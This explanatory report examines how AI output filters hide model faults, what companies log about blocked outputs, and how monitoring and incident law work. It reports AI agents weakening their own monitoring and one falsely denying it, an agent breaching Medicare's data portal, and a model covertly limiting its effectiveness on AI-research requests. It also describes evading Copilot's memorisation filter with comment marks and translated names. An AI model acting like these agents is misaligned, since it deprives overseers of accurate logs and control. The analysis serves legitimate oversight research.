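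Popov and Strigini still consider planted faults useful for debugging a checker and as a minimum standard. A product that fails on a basic set of them is probably inadequate, even if passing proves little. They urge researchers to compare predictions from these tests with what happens in operation. A company could do this if it keeps its block log and reviews delivered outputs.

Developers need to measure a filter again whenever they change its model, because even a better model can leave users worse off, as in the earlier example of retraining. Popov and Strigini's reasoning implies that a change to the model is certain to help only if it corrects some bad drafts and causes no new ones, which retraining rarely guarantees.

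### Shared blind spots

Lundteigen separates the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, the feature that lets one cause affect several parts. In the councillor's case, the root cause is the lack of reliable information about her, and the coupling factor would be similar training data for the model and the filter. Developers may be unable to remove the root cause, because they can't find facts about everyone, but they can remove the coupling factor by checking accusations against court records.

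Engineers usually allow for shared causes with a number called beta, the fraction of failures that hit all the redundant parts at once. Lundteigen gives a typical range of 1 to 10 per cent for dangerous undetected failures. The effect is larger than those percentages suggest. Take two devices, either of which can do the job alone, each with one undetected dangerous failure per million hours and a yearly test on the same day. The probability that both are out of action is about

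[(1 − β)λDU·T]² / 3 + β·λDU·T / 2

This comes to 0.000026 with no shared causes and 0.00024, more than nine times as high, with a beta of 5 per cent. Almost all of the higher figure comes from the second term.

A filter faces the same kind of limit. Suppose 5 per cent of bad drafts occur because the model lacks knowledge that the filter also lacks, and the filter misses all of them. On the other bad drafts, the filter fails independently of the model and misses one in a thousand. Its overall miss rate is about 5.1 per cent, and catching every one of those other drafts would reduce it only to 5 per cent.

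Because common-cause failures are rare, engineers often estimate beta from expert judgement or checklists. One checklist that Lundteigen reproduces, adapted from a machinery standard, gives 8 points for using different technologies in the redundant parts and 10 for using different physical principles. A high total means a low beta. A filter built from the same model as the one it checks would presumably score no points for either. The checklist also gives 9 points if designers analyse failures in the field and use the results to improve the design, which developers can't do with failures that a filter blocks without recording.

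*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that gives some idea of how much checks on prompts and checks on answers can overlap. The researchers used a filter to check 1,097 prompts written to get around safeguards. Models fine-tuned to answer harmful questions responded to the prompts that got through, and the same filter then checked the answers.

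| Filter | Prompts let through | Llama 3B answers let through | Qwen 7B answers let through | Mistral 24B answers let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 34% | 59% | 61% | 67% |
| Shield Gemma | 79% | 83% | 86% | 90% |

Between 20 and 23 per cent of the prompts got past both of Llama Guard's checks, compared with the roughly 12 per cent expected if the second check had been as strict as the first and independent of it. The difference could come from blind spots that the checks share, or from harmless answers that the filter was right to let through. The experiment doesn't suggest that a filter is worse at catching harmful answers from models in its own family. Llama Guard, which Meta built from a Llama model, let through fewer of the Llama model's answers than of the others', but so did Shield Gemma, which Google built from its Gemma models. The experiment included only three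 models, which differed in size and maker, so a modest family effect could easily go unnoticed. Ball and colleagues also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient external filter can distinguish from safe ones.

Having different people build the filter doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes. Popov and Strigini argue against the belief that independently developed programs fail independently, citing an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson and a theoretical analysis by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, both from the mid-1980s. The theoretical reason is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

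Two teams working separately might each build a detector that catches 90 per cent of the bad drafts that are easy to recognise and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Given 50 bad drafts of each kind, each detector would catch 50 of the 100. If they failed independently, both would miss 25 of the same drafts, but here both would miss about 41, nearly all of them hard. Both would also catch about 41, so a developer who used one detector to estimate the recall of the other would calculate a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 bad drafts, instead of 100.

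A weaker detector could give a better estimate. Suppose a check against court records catches only 20 per cent of the bad drafts, because most records are not online, but catches hard-to-detect drafts as often as easy ones. It catches 20 drafts. The first detector caught 50, including 10 of those 20, so the estimate is 50 × 20 / 10 = 100, which is the correct total.

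## AI products that suppressed bad outputs without repairing the model

When a company learns that its AI model produces a harmful output, it can usually block that output much sooner than it can change the model. OpenAI blocked false statements about real people, Google blocked a racist photo label, and GitHub blocked code copied from training data. In most of these cases the developer knew about the failure, and the block hid it from everyone else.

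### False statements about people

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, is a real counterpart to the town councillor in the earlier examples. In 2023 ChatGPT listed him among the people found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, an entity of the country's central bank. Hood had worked there, but his lawyers say he reported the bribes. Members of the public told him about the accusation, according to Fortune (2023).

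Hood threatened to sue and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) suggests that this filter was probably the start of the list of names that ChatGPT refused to print in late 2024. The names stopped a conversation in ChatGPT but had no effect in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The block therefore did not protect users of those products from the bribery story.

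The evidence for why ChatGPT blocked Hood's name is good, but there is little to explain the other names. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about the law professor Jonathan Turley and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Turley wrote about it in April 2023 but said that OpenAI never contacted him. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reported that another law professor, Jonathan Zittrain, had not asked for a block and did not know why there was one. Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, was not blocked. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed the explanation in Ars Technica as speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases and said only that ChatGPT may withhold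 some information about people "to protect their privacy".

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy lawyer, asked OpenAI to correct or erase the wrong date of birth that ChatGPT kept giving for him. According to *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), a statement by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block the date on prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, that he was the complainant.

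noyb's *Complaint* (2025) sets out the group's second case, which concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. This was false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. The Decoder later reported that the company was still reviewing his case.

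ChatGPT stopped generating this story after OpenAI enabled it to search the web for people users ask about. Like an output filter, web search leaves the model's tendency to invent crimes in place.

Lawyers disagree about whether false data remains in a model after a company suppresses the output. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that it may, and that companies cannot just "hide" false data from users while they continue to process it internally. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, imply that there may be no false data to find, because the model generates a hallucination afresh rather than reproducing a mistake in the training data. They call this an inherent feature of such models, not a bug.

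If they are right, OpenAI has no record of Holmen's invented murders to delete. It would have to make the model less likely to invent things about anyone it has little information on. But noyb requests a narrower remedy. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, until it is accurate about Holmen. That might well stop this story, but it might not protect the next person, just as blocking Hood's name did not protect Holmen.

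A company may be able to look up little of what its training data contains about a person. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a Dutch case in which someone asked OpenAI for all the personal data about them that it had used in training. OpenAI answered that it has no index linking its training data to particular people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but it found no instance of this person's. It also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. Unlike blocking a name, this filtering affects later models, but it can't remove an accusation that was never in the training data.

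### What regulators have decided

Both of noyb's complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Neither has settled whether blocking an output is enough to comply. The Irish Data Protection Commission took over both because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the complaint about Schrems's birthday as still pending in late 2025, and noyb still listed Holmen's as pending in November 2026.

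In November 2024, Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR decision that any European authority had made on the public launch of generative AI.

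The court held that the Italian regulator lost jurisdiction once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognised. Christakis and Monga (2026) find this unpersuasive in *Establish, Then Escape?*. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as PPC Land reported when the full reasoning appeared in May.

The Irish regulator's dealings with Meta give the best hint of its attitude. Meta paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 and resumed in May 2025 with new safeguards. Cross-Border Data Forum says these included output filtering, removing identifying details from the data, and making it easier for people to object. Accepting a filter as one of several safeguards does not necessarily mean the regulator accepts it as a substitute for accuracy.

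### Google Photos

In the summer of 2015, software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google's Photos app, released that May, had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google stopped applying the label to any photo. An executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

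Google knew roughly what had gone wrong. Two former employees told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

The block was still in place more than two years later. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking all four words. Searches for baboons and orangutans worked well.

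In 2023 The New York Times repeated the test with 44 images and found that the app no longer labelled baboons or orangutans either. Lemurs were the only primates it still labelled. The sample was small, but a Google spokesman confirmed that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. The block therefore lasted at least eight years, and Google widened it at some point.

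It is harder to say what was still wrong with the model. Google said it had improved its technology and diversified its image datasets, but users never got to judge the result. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate tool for searching the web with a photo, it didn't name the animal but showed pictures of other gorillas. This suggests that the software could recognise gorillas and that Google was suppressing the word, but it doesn't establish that the software had stopped confusing Black people with gorillas. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple (whose app had the same gap) could now tell the difference but did not want to risk their reputations.

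Google's reluctance to remove the block is understandable, because even a much better model might still make this mistake too often. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018. If each stored 1,000 photos of people (an invented figure), a classifier that made the mistake once in a billion photos would still make it 500 times. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, Google would have to test about three billion photos without seeing the mistake.

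Blocking a few words also did not prevent related mistakes. In 2020 one of Google's image-labelling services tagged a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer as a "gun", according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Years after the Photos incident, staff found in internal testing that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that Google rushed to fix the problem before customers had the product. The article does not describe the fix, which may also have been a block.

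### Memorised text

Language models can recite passages from their training data, including other people's code and private details. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, let users block suggestions that matched public code. With this option on, it withheld any suggestion that shared roughly 150 characters with a training example.

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tried to get past this filter with a well-known function from the video game Quake. Copilot stopped before completing the function when given its opening lines. When the researchers put a comment mark in front of each line, Copilot wrote out the whole function with comment marks. It also completed the function when they translated the variable names into French. Some unaltered prompts also worked, because Copilot changed a few capitals or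 made small errors, and the filter then let the copy through.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so the team built a stricter one. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence found in the training data. If so, the model has to pick another token. Searching 800 gigabytes of text at every step would be too slow, so the filter uses a compact index called a Bloom filter, which sometimes flags new text as a match but never misses a sequence it contains. In the experiments, the 1.6-gigabyte index covered sequences that occurred at least ten times in the training data.

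The researchers tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training data is public. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage from that data, had it write the next 50, and scored the result against the original with a standard measure of overlap. An exact copy scores 1, and they counted anything above 0.75 as memorised. With the filter on, the average score stayed at around 0.6 for models of every size. The filter clearly reduced copying, especially of passages that occurred many times in the training data.

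Yet some outputs remained very close to the original. If the filter changes one token in ten, the model can swap "and" for "&" and continue reciting. A log of these interventions would record each one as a success, even when the user received a near copy.

Even without a filter, counting only exact matches underestimates memorisation. When Ippolito and colleagues also counted close copies, they found up to twice as many memorised passages. If half of all copying is inexact, a filter that stops every exact copy stops only half of the copying. The team cautions that its similarity threshold of 0.75 for close copies could count too many passages or too few. The models are also long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but any filter that looks only for exact matches will still miss close copies.

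### The case for blocking

Hood gave OpenAI 28 days. Even noyb says a person can't be sure a false output is permanently gone unless the company retrains the entire model, and OpenAI was very unlikely to do that within a month for one mayor. Blocking was probably the only remedy available in time. People who would have preferred that OpenAI repair the model should still want the accusation blocked in the meantime.

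The drawbacks of repairing a model can also outweigh the benefits. In 2022 the most reliable way to prevent memorisation was differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. But it made models worse, and Ippolito and colleagues report that no leading large language model used it. Removing duplicate passages from the training data reduced memorisation but gave no guarantee against it. They conclude that filters against exact copying are necessary but not sufficient.

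Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended the removal of the gorilla label on similar grounds. Few people need to search for gorillas, and a repeat of the mistake would do real harm. But she supported removing it "at least for a while", and eight years is longer than that suggests. Her argument justifies the block, but it doesn't excuse Google from checking whether the fault was still there and telling people what it found.

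Blocking names also caused problems. Anyone who shared a blocked name had trouble using ChatGPT, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, found that an attacker could stop a session by hiding "David Mayer" in faint type in an image. A list of names also protects only the people on it. Web search was a better stopgap in this respect because it could help people who didn't know what ChatGPT was saying about them.

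### Who did not know

These cases are poor evidence that filters hide model failures from developers. In most of them, the company added the block because it already knew about the failure.

| What the company blocked | Did it know of the model's fault? | Who lost sight of the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood's name | Yes, from his legal threat | ChatGPT's users, and Hood himself |
| David Mayer's name | There may have been no fault to know about | Nobody, as far as is known |
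| Labels for apes and monkeys | Yes, including the likely cause | Users and outside researchers |
| Exact copies of public code | Yes, that was why GitHub built the filter | Users who switched the filter on |
| Close copies of public code | Possibly not | Anyone who counted only exact matches |

Of these cases, the close copies come nearest to a failure that the developers did not know about. Both GitHub and OpenAI could see that the model memorised code, but they may not have known how much. Ippolito and colleagues sent their paper to researchers at both companies before submitting it, but they do not say whether either company already knew. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model, so GitHub had the filter but had not trained the model.

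In the David Mayer case, OpenAI seems not to have known what its own filter was doing. A report in the AI Incident Database recounts that the company first gave the general explanation about privacy and only later said that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. The first statement may have been a stock reply, but it is also what one would expect if the people answering questions did not know why the name was on the list. Any block carries this risk if it stays in place after the staff who added it have forgotten why.

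Hiding a known failure from outsiders also removes their evidence of it. Holmen could give the regulator a link to the conversation in which ChatGPT called him a murderer, but someone whose name stops the chat can show only an error message. Google's block left users with a minor inconvenience instead of an offensive error, which gave the company little reason to hurry to retrain its model. Apple's product had a similar gap, and the complaint The New York Times found about it came in 2019 from an iPhone user who couldn't find monkeys in their photos.

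Outsiders can't tell whether the lower pressure delayed any repair. Google may have neglected the problem once the headlines stopped, or it may have worked on it for eight years without reaching an error rate it trusted. OpenAI did investigate and remove the cause of its models' habit of mentioning goblins, which users could see and complain about, but that fault was much easier to trace than a tendency to invent crimes.

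Public cases are also likely to involve developers who knew about the failure, because someone has to notice a failure before it can become public. Members of the public saw the accusation against Hood, Alciné saw the label on his own photos, and Ippolito's team went looking for copied text. If a filter had blocked a certain kind of bad draft since a product launched, and nobody read the log, no user would have seen one and no journalist would have written about it. The lack of a clear public example of a developer who knew nothing about a failure is therefore weak evidence that such ignorance is rare.

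## What AI companies record about blocked outputs

AI companies' technical documentation and privacy policies describe who receives a record when a filter blocks an output. They are more useful here than public cases, which can't show how often a filter hides a failure that nobody has noticed. Most companies tell the builder of a product that a block happened and give a broad reason, but they rarely return the whole draft. They also publish very little about whether blocked drafts reach the people who could retrain the model.

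### What product builders receive

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a response, the builder usually receives one of five categories: "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (help with developing competing AI models), "reasoning_extraction" (requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning) or "general_harms". The refusal also includes a count of the tokens the model wrote. A count above zero means the classifier interrupted a draft. If the count is zero, the classifier acted before any output appeared, so there is no draft to learn from.

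Builders who stream text as the model writes it already have the beginning of an interrupted draft. Anthropic tells them to treat this text as incomplete and discard it. That is sensible advice about what to show users, but builders who follow it literally also delete the only part of the draft Anthropic returned.

Refusals arrive as successful responses, so Anthropic warns that a builder who monitors only error rates won't see them. In a batch, a refused request is marked as succeeded. If the model itself declines to answer, the refusal is ordinary text with no special marker, and the builder has to read the response to recognise it.

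Rerouting leaves a fuller record but is awkward to count. If another Claude model takes over, the response names it and marks the point of the switch. The rest of that conversation may then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Suppose a classifier blocks the third message of a 20-message conversation and the substitute answers everything from then on. A builder who counts marked switches gets 1, which is the number of blocks. Counting the substitute's answers gives 18, which is the number of answers that give no evidence of how the original model would have behaved.

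As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in the three categories where it "measures low volumes of false positives": biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction. The company evidently measures false blocks by category and presumably finds more of them in cybersecurity and general harms, although it doesn't give the numbers.

OpenAI's blocks are harder to interpret because some apply to a customer's account rather than a particular output. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose traffic looks suspicious too often may temporarily lose access to a model, and its requests then return the error code "cyber_policy". Customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI does not store their prompts and outputs, can get the same code for a single suspicious request. Customers therefore can't tell from the code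 alone whether their latest request caused the block.

When OpenAI suspects misuse in biology or chemistry, it may hold back a response while it runs more checks. If the response fails those checks, the builder receives none of it. When OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, the request logs showed which model answered, and OpenAI asked users to report switches they thought were mistaken.

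Microsoft returns more detail about content than either of the other companies. Its filter grades text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In Microsoft's example, the filter blocks text graded medium or high and allows text graded low, but the builder receives the grade in every case. Reviewers can therefore find outputs that the filter almost blocked. The results also list the prompt and the output separately, so a builder can tell which one triggered the filter.

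Some of Microsoft's optional checks provide more detail. If an output matches code in a public GitHub repository, the builder receives a link to the repository and the licence. This is much better evidence of memorisation than a count of blocks. Another check looks for claims that a source document doesn't support. It can mark where such a claim begins and ends in the output, but only when it reports without blocking.

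According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers needed approval to turn off blocking for the four main categories while still receiving the reports. Microsoft told customers the same thing in 2026. AWS leaves the choice to the builder. Its *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that takes no action but reports the type of content, the filter's confidence and the setting that would have applied. AWS recommends this mode for testing a filter before deployment. It is less clear whether AWS returns blocked drafts, because its *GuardrailTraceAssessment* defines one optional field only as "The output from the model", which could mean the text before or after filtering.

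According to Google's 2025 documentation for its Gemini models, a blocked response similarly omits the text but includes the finish reason "SAFETY" and a rating of how likely the text is to be harmful in each category. People building apps with Gemini can also choose a setting that returns all responses along with their ratings.

| Service | What the builder learns about a block | Draft text returned | Reports without blocking | Disclosure of rerouting |
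|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of five categories, or none | Only what had already streamed | No such setting described | In the response |
| OpenAI | An error code, sometimes an alert | Only what had already streamed | For some agent requests | In request logs, for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Microsoft Azure | Category, severity, whether the filter acted | Only what had already streamed | Yes, sometimes with approval | Not a filter option |
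| Amazon Bedrock | Type, confidence, action | Unclear | Yes | Not a filter option |
| Google Gemini (2025) | Category and probability | Only what had already streamed | Yes | Not a filter option |

A developer may not be able to find out why a content filter stopped a job. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer running a research model on Microsoft's platform described jobs that stopped with "content filter" as the only reason given. The files the model was reading seemed harmless, and some inputs worked. The developer asked how to see what had triggered the filter and whether the intermediate results could be logged.

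Most of these categories describe forbidden content because the companies designed them to stop misuse, so they don't fit an invented prison sentence well. Microsoft and AWS also offer checks that compare an output with a source text to look for false statements, but those checks need a reliable text about the councillor.

### When OpenAI stops an agent

OpenAI has one system that looks for failures of the model rather than misuse by the customer. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the system monitors agents built on Astra models. It pauses or ends a conversation if the agent may have misunderstood its instructions while accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The user can usually read an explanation and compare it with what they wanted the agent to do. If the agent was right, the user may be able to let it continue. OpenAI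 cautions that a stop does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

Businesses can receive alerts about these events on their own servers. Each alert identifies the model, the request and the response, and OpenAI gives it one of four labels: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity, or other. The alert also includes a written reason, which adds little because OpenAI derives it from the label. Customers with zero data retention don't get the written reason, but OpenAI can give some of them a generated explanation for a limited time.

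An alert also doesn't prove that the system prevented anything. Monitoring runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent may already have deleted a file by the time the system reacts. One field in the alert shows whether OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this "does not confirm that response execution stopped". It therefore advises users to check the work the agent has already done.

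Coverage depends on which API the builder uses and how. The system can stop an agent only if the builder uses certain features of OpenAI's Responses API that link requests from the same conversation. Without those features, OpenAI can send an alert but does not stop the agent automatically. Requests through the older Chat Completions API trigger neither alerts nor automatic stops, so a company using it could have no record of suspected mistakes that would have been logged if the same agent had done the same tasks through the Responses API.

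OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its models more closely than its customers' use. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories" (the whole sequence of an agent's steps) during internal development and deployment, including the model's written reasoning. OpenAI can therefore see much more of what goes wrong in internal use than in its customers' products.

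### What the companies keep

A log kept by someone building on a model is of little use to the company that made the model unless that company keeps one too. The large companies do keep flagged conversations, but how long they keep them and who controls them vary.

| Where people use the model | What the company keeps | For how long | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer apps, flagged chats | Inputs and outputs; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years | Anthropic |
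| Anthropic's strongest models, bought from Anthropic | All prompts and outputs | 30 days, or longer if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | AWS staff, after a flag |
| OpenAI's API | Logs that may include prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days by default | OpenAI |
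| Most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Automated systems |

Anthropic keeps the text of chats that its classifiers flag as violations of its usage policy for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. After deleting the text, Anthropic could still count how often its classifiers had flagged something, but it could no longer check whether they were right.

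Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company began requiring 30 days of storage for business customers' conversations in June 2026. Some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one works, and each looks unremarkable alone. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

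The same records could help find a fault in the model. Sorting blocked drafts by customer would reveal an attacker, while sorting by topic would reveal the model's tendency to invent crimes. But a 30-day limit on keeping the records makes rare faults hard to see. A fault that caused one blocked draft every three weeks would cause about 17 in a year, but the log would never hold more than two at once unless somebody had saved the earlier ones.

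It is also unclear whether the logs include complete drafts. Anthropic says it keeps "outputs generated by" these models. Read literally, that includes text a classifier blocked before delivery, but the policy does not specifically address blocked text. OpenAI says only that its logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, the model's maker may see no record of blocked outputs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in a November 2026 version for its European cloud, states that AWS stores and processes the retained prompts and outputs itself and doesn't share them with the models' makers. If Claude Fable 5 produces a bad draft on Bedrock and a classifier flags it, an AWS employee may read it, but that employee can't retrain Claude. In an April 2026 version, AWS said it might share anonymised classifier statistics with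 model makers. Anthropic could learn from these that blocks had become more common, but not what the blocked outputs contained. The November version doesn't mention sharing statistics, though this may reflect different rules for Europe.

Customers are pushing for even less sharing. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties to control who reads their data, and many of them objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a new arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse and send any flags straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, so Anthropic employees don't have to review anything.

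Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a different approach, a system called Private Safety Processing that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrowly defined signal. OpenAI planned to begin introducing it in September. OpenAI has long made one exception to zero data retention. It keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for people to review, because the law requires it to report them.

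These arrangements protect confidential data, and a hospital has good reason to insist on them. They also further separate the people who see a bad draft from the people who could fix the fault behind it. For example, a bank's security team will want to know whether a flag means an employee's password has been stolen, but if the flag turns out to be the model's mistake, the team has no obvious reason to tell Anthropic.

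### Whether training teams see blocked outputs

Privacy rules prevent companies from repairing a model in the most direct way, by training it on its own blocked drafts. OpenAI has not used data from its API for training since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will. Both companies could still study the flagged drafts they are allowed to read and write their own training examples to correct the faults, but neither describes doing so.

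ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, keeps a mid-2026 copy of Anthropic's privacy policy. Under that version, consumer users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but Anthropic can still use flagged conversations for "model improvement" to detect harmful content better, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research. An earlier version was narrower, allowing Anthropic to use flagged conversations to improve enforcement, including by "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team".

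The earlier wording describes using blocked outputs to improve the filter. The later wording is broad enough to allow using them to improve Claude as well, but the policy doesn't disclose whether any flagged drafts reach the people who train Claude. None of the OpenAI, Microsoft or AWS documents described here sets out a process for sending blocked outputs to model trainers either.

### What outsiders can check

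Anthropic briefly ran a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) that the model would identify requests about developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. A researcher who tested the model on such work would have recorded its weaker answers as the best it could do. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" over the policy in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

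Anthropic soon reversed the decision. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Competing AI models are now one of the five categories that Anthropic reports to builders.

Tools for outside testers have also improved. Evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records a classifier's refusal and its category separately from the model's answer. Testers can choose whether a second model takes over after a refusal. If they leave that option off, they can count the questions a classifier stopped, but they still don't learn what the model would have written.

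Outsiders need separate results for the model and its filter to judge each one, and system cards are the natural place to publish them. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological information and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. When OpenAI simulated its monitor on those conversations, the monitor missed four, for a recall of 98.7 per cent. A sample of that size gives 95 per cent confidence that recall on similar conversations is above about 97 per cent. Recall doesn't measure how often the model gives unsafe answers to ordinary users, and without that rate nobody can calculate how many bad drafts the monitor stops or misses in a day.

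Statements about the model alone are valuable for the same reason. OpenAI credits new training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, against attempts to bypass its rules. If that improvement is in the model, it will remain when a builder uses a weaker filter. Anthropic is unusually well placed to publish a comparison because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Running both on the same prompts would show what the safeguards stop, as long as the results counted refusals and rerouted answers separately.

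Even a reviewer with confidential access may be unsure how far to trust a company's risk assessment. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR thought the claim was probably right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it was not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

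METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one organisation's judgement, and outsiders can't check it because the examples remain confidential. Still, it is direct evidence that readers of the public report would have overestimated how much the monitoring catches.

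By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one June incident, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. These incidents got past the safeguards, so they can't show how many similar actions OpenAI's filters stopped.

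*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases, described by OpenAI on 20 October, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, and says that one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might merely have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory. To its credit, the company did find out. But a log that an agent can affect is weaker evidence than one it can't, because a period with no recorded problems could mean either good behaviour or missing records.

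### What the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States require AI companies to report certain incidents. These laws define an incident mainly by the harm it causes, so companies usually don't have to report a harmful output that a filter successfully blocked.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

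- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a filter blocks the accusation against the councillor, none of these happens. If the filter misses it, a lawyer could argue that the third has happened, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

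A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its deadlines for a first report range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm. Near misses can also be a reason for a company to update its model's safety report, which is a weaker duty than reporting each one. Treating every block as a near miss would be impractical, since the filter in the earlier example stops 990 bad drafts in every million. A sudden rise in blocked instructions for making a pathogen would more plausibly count as one.

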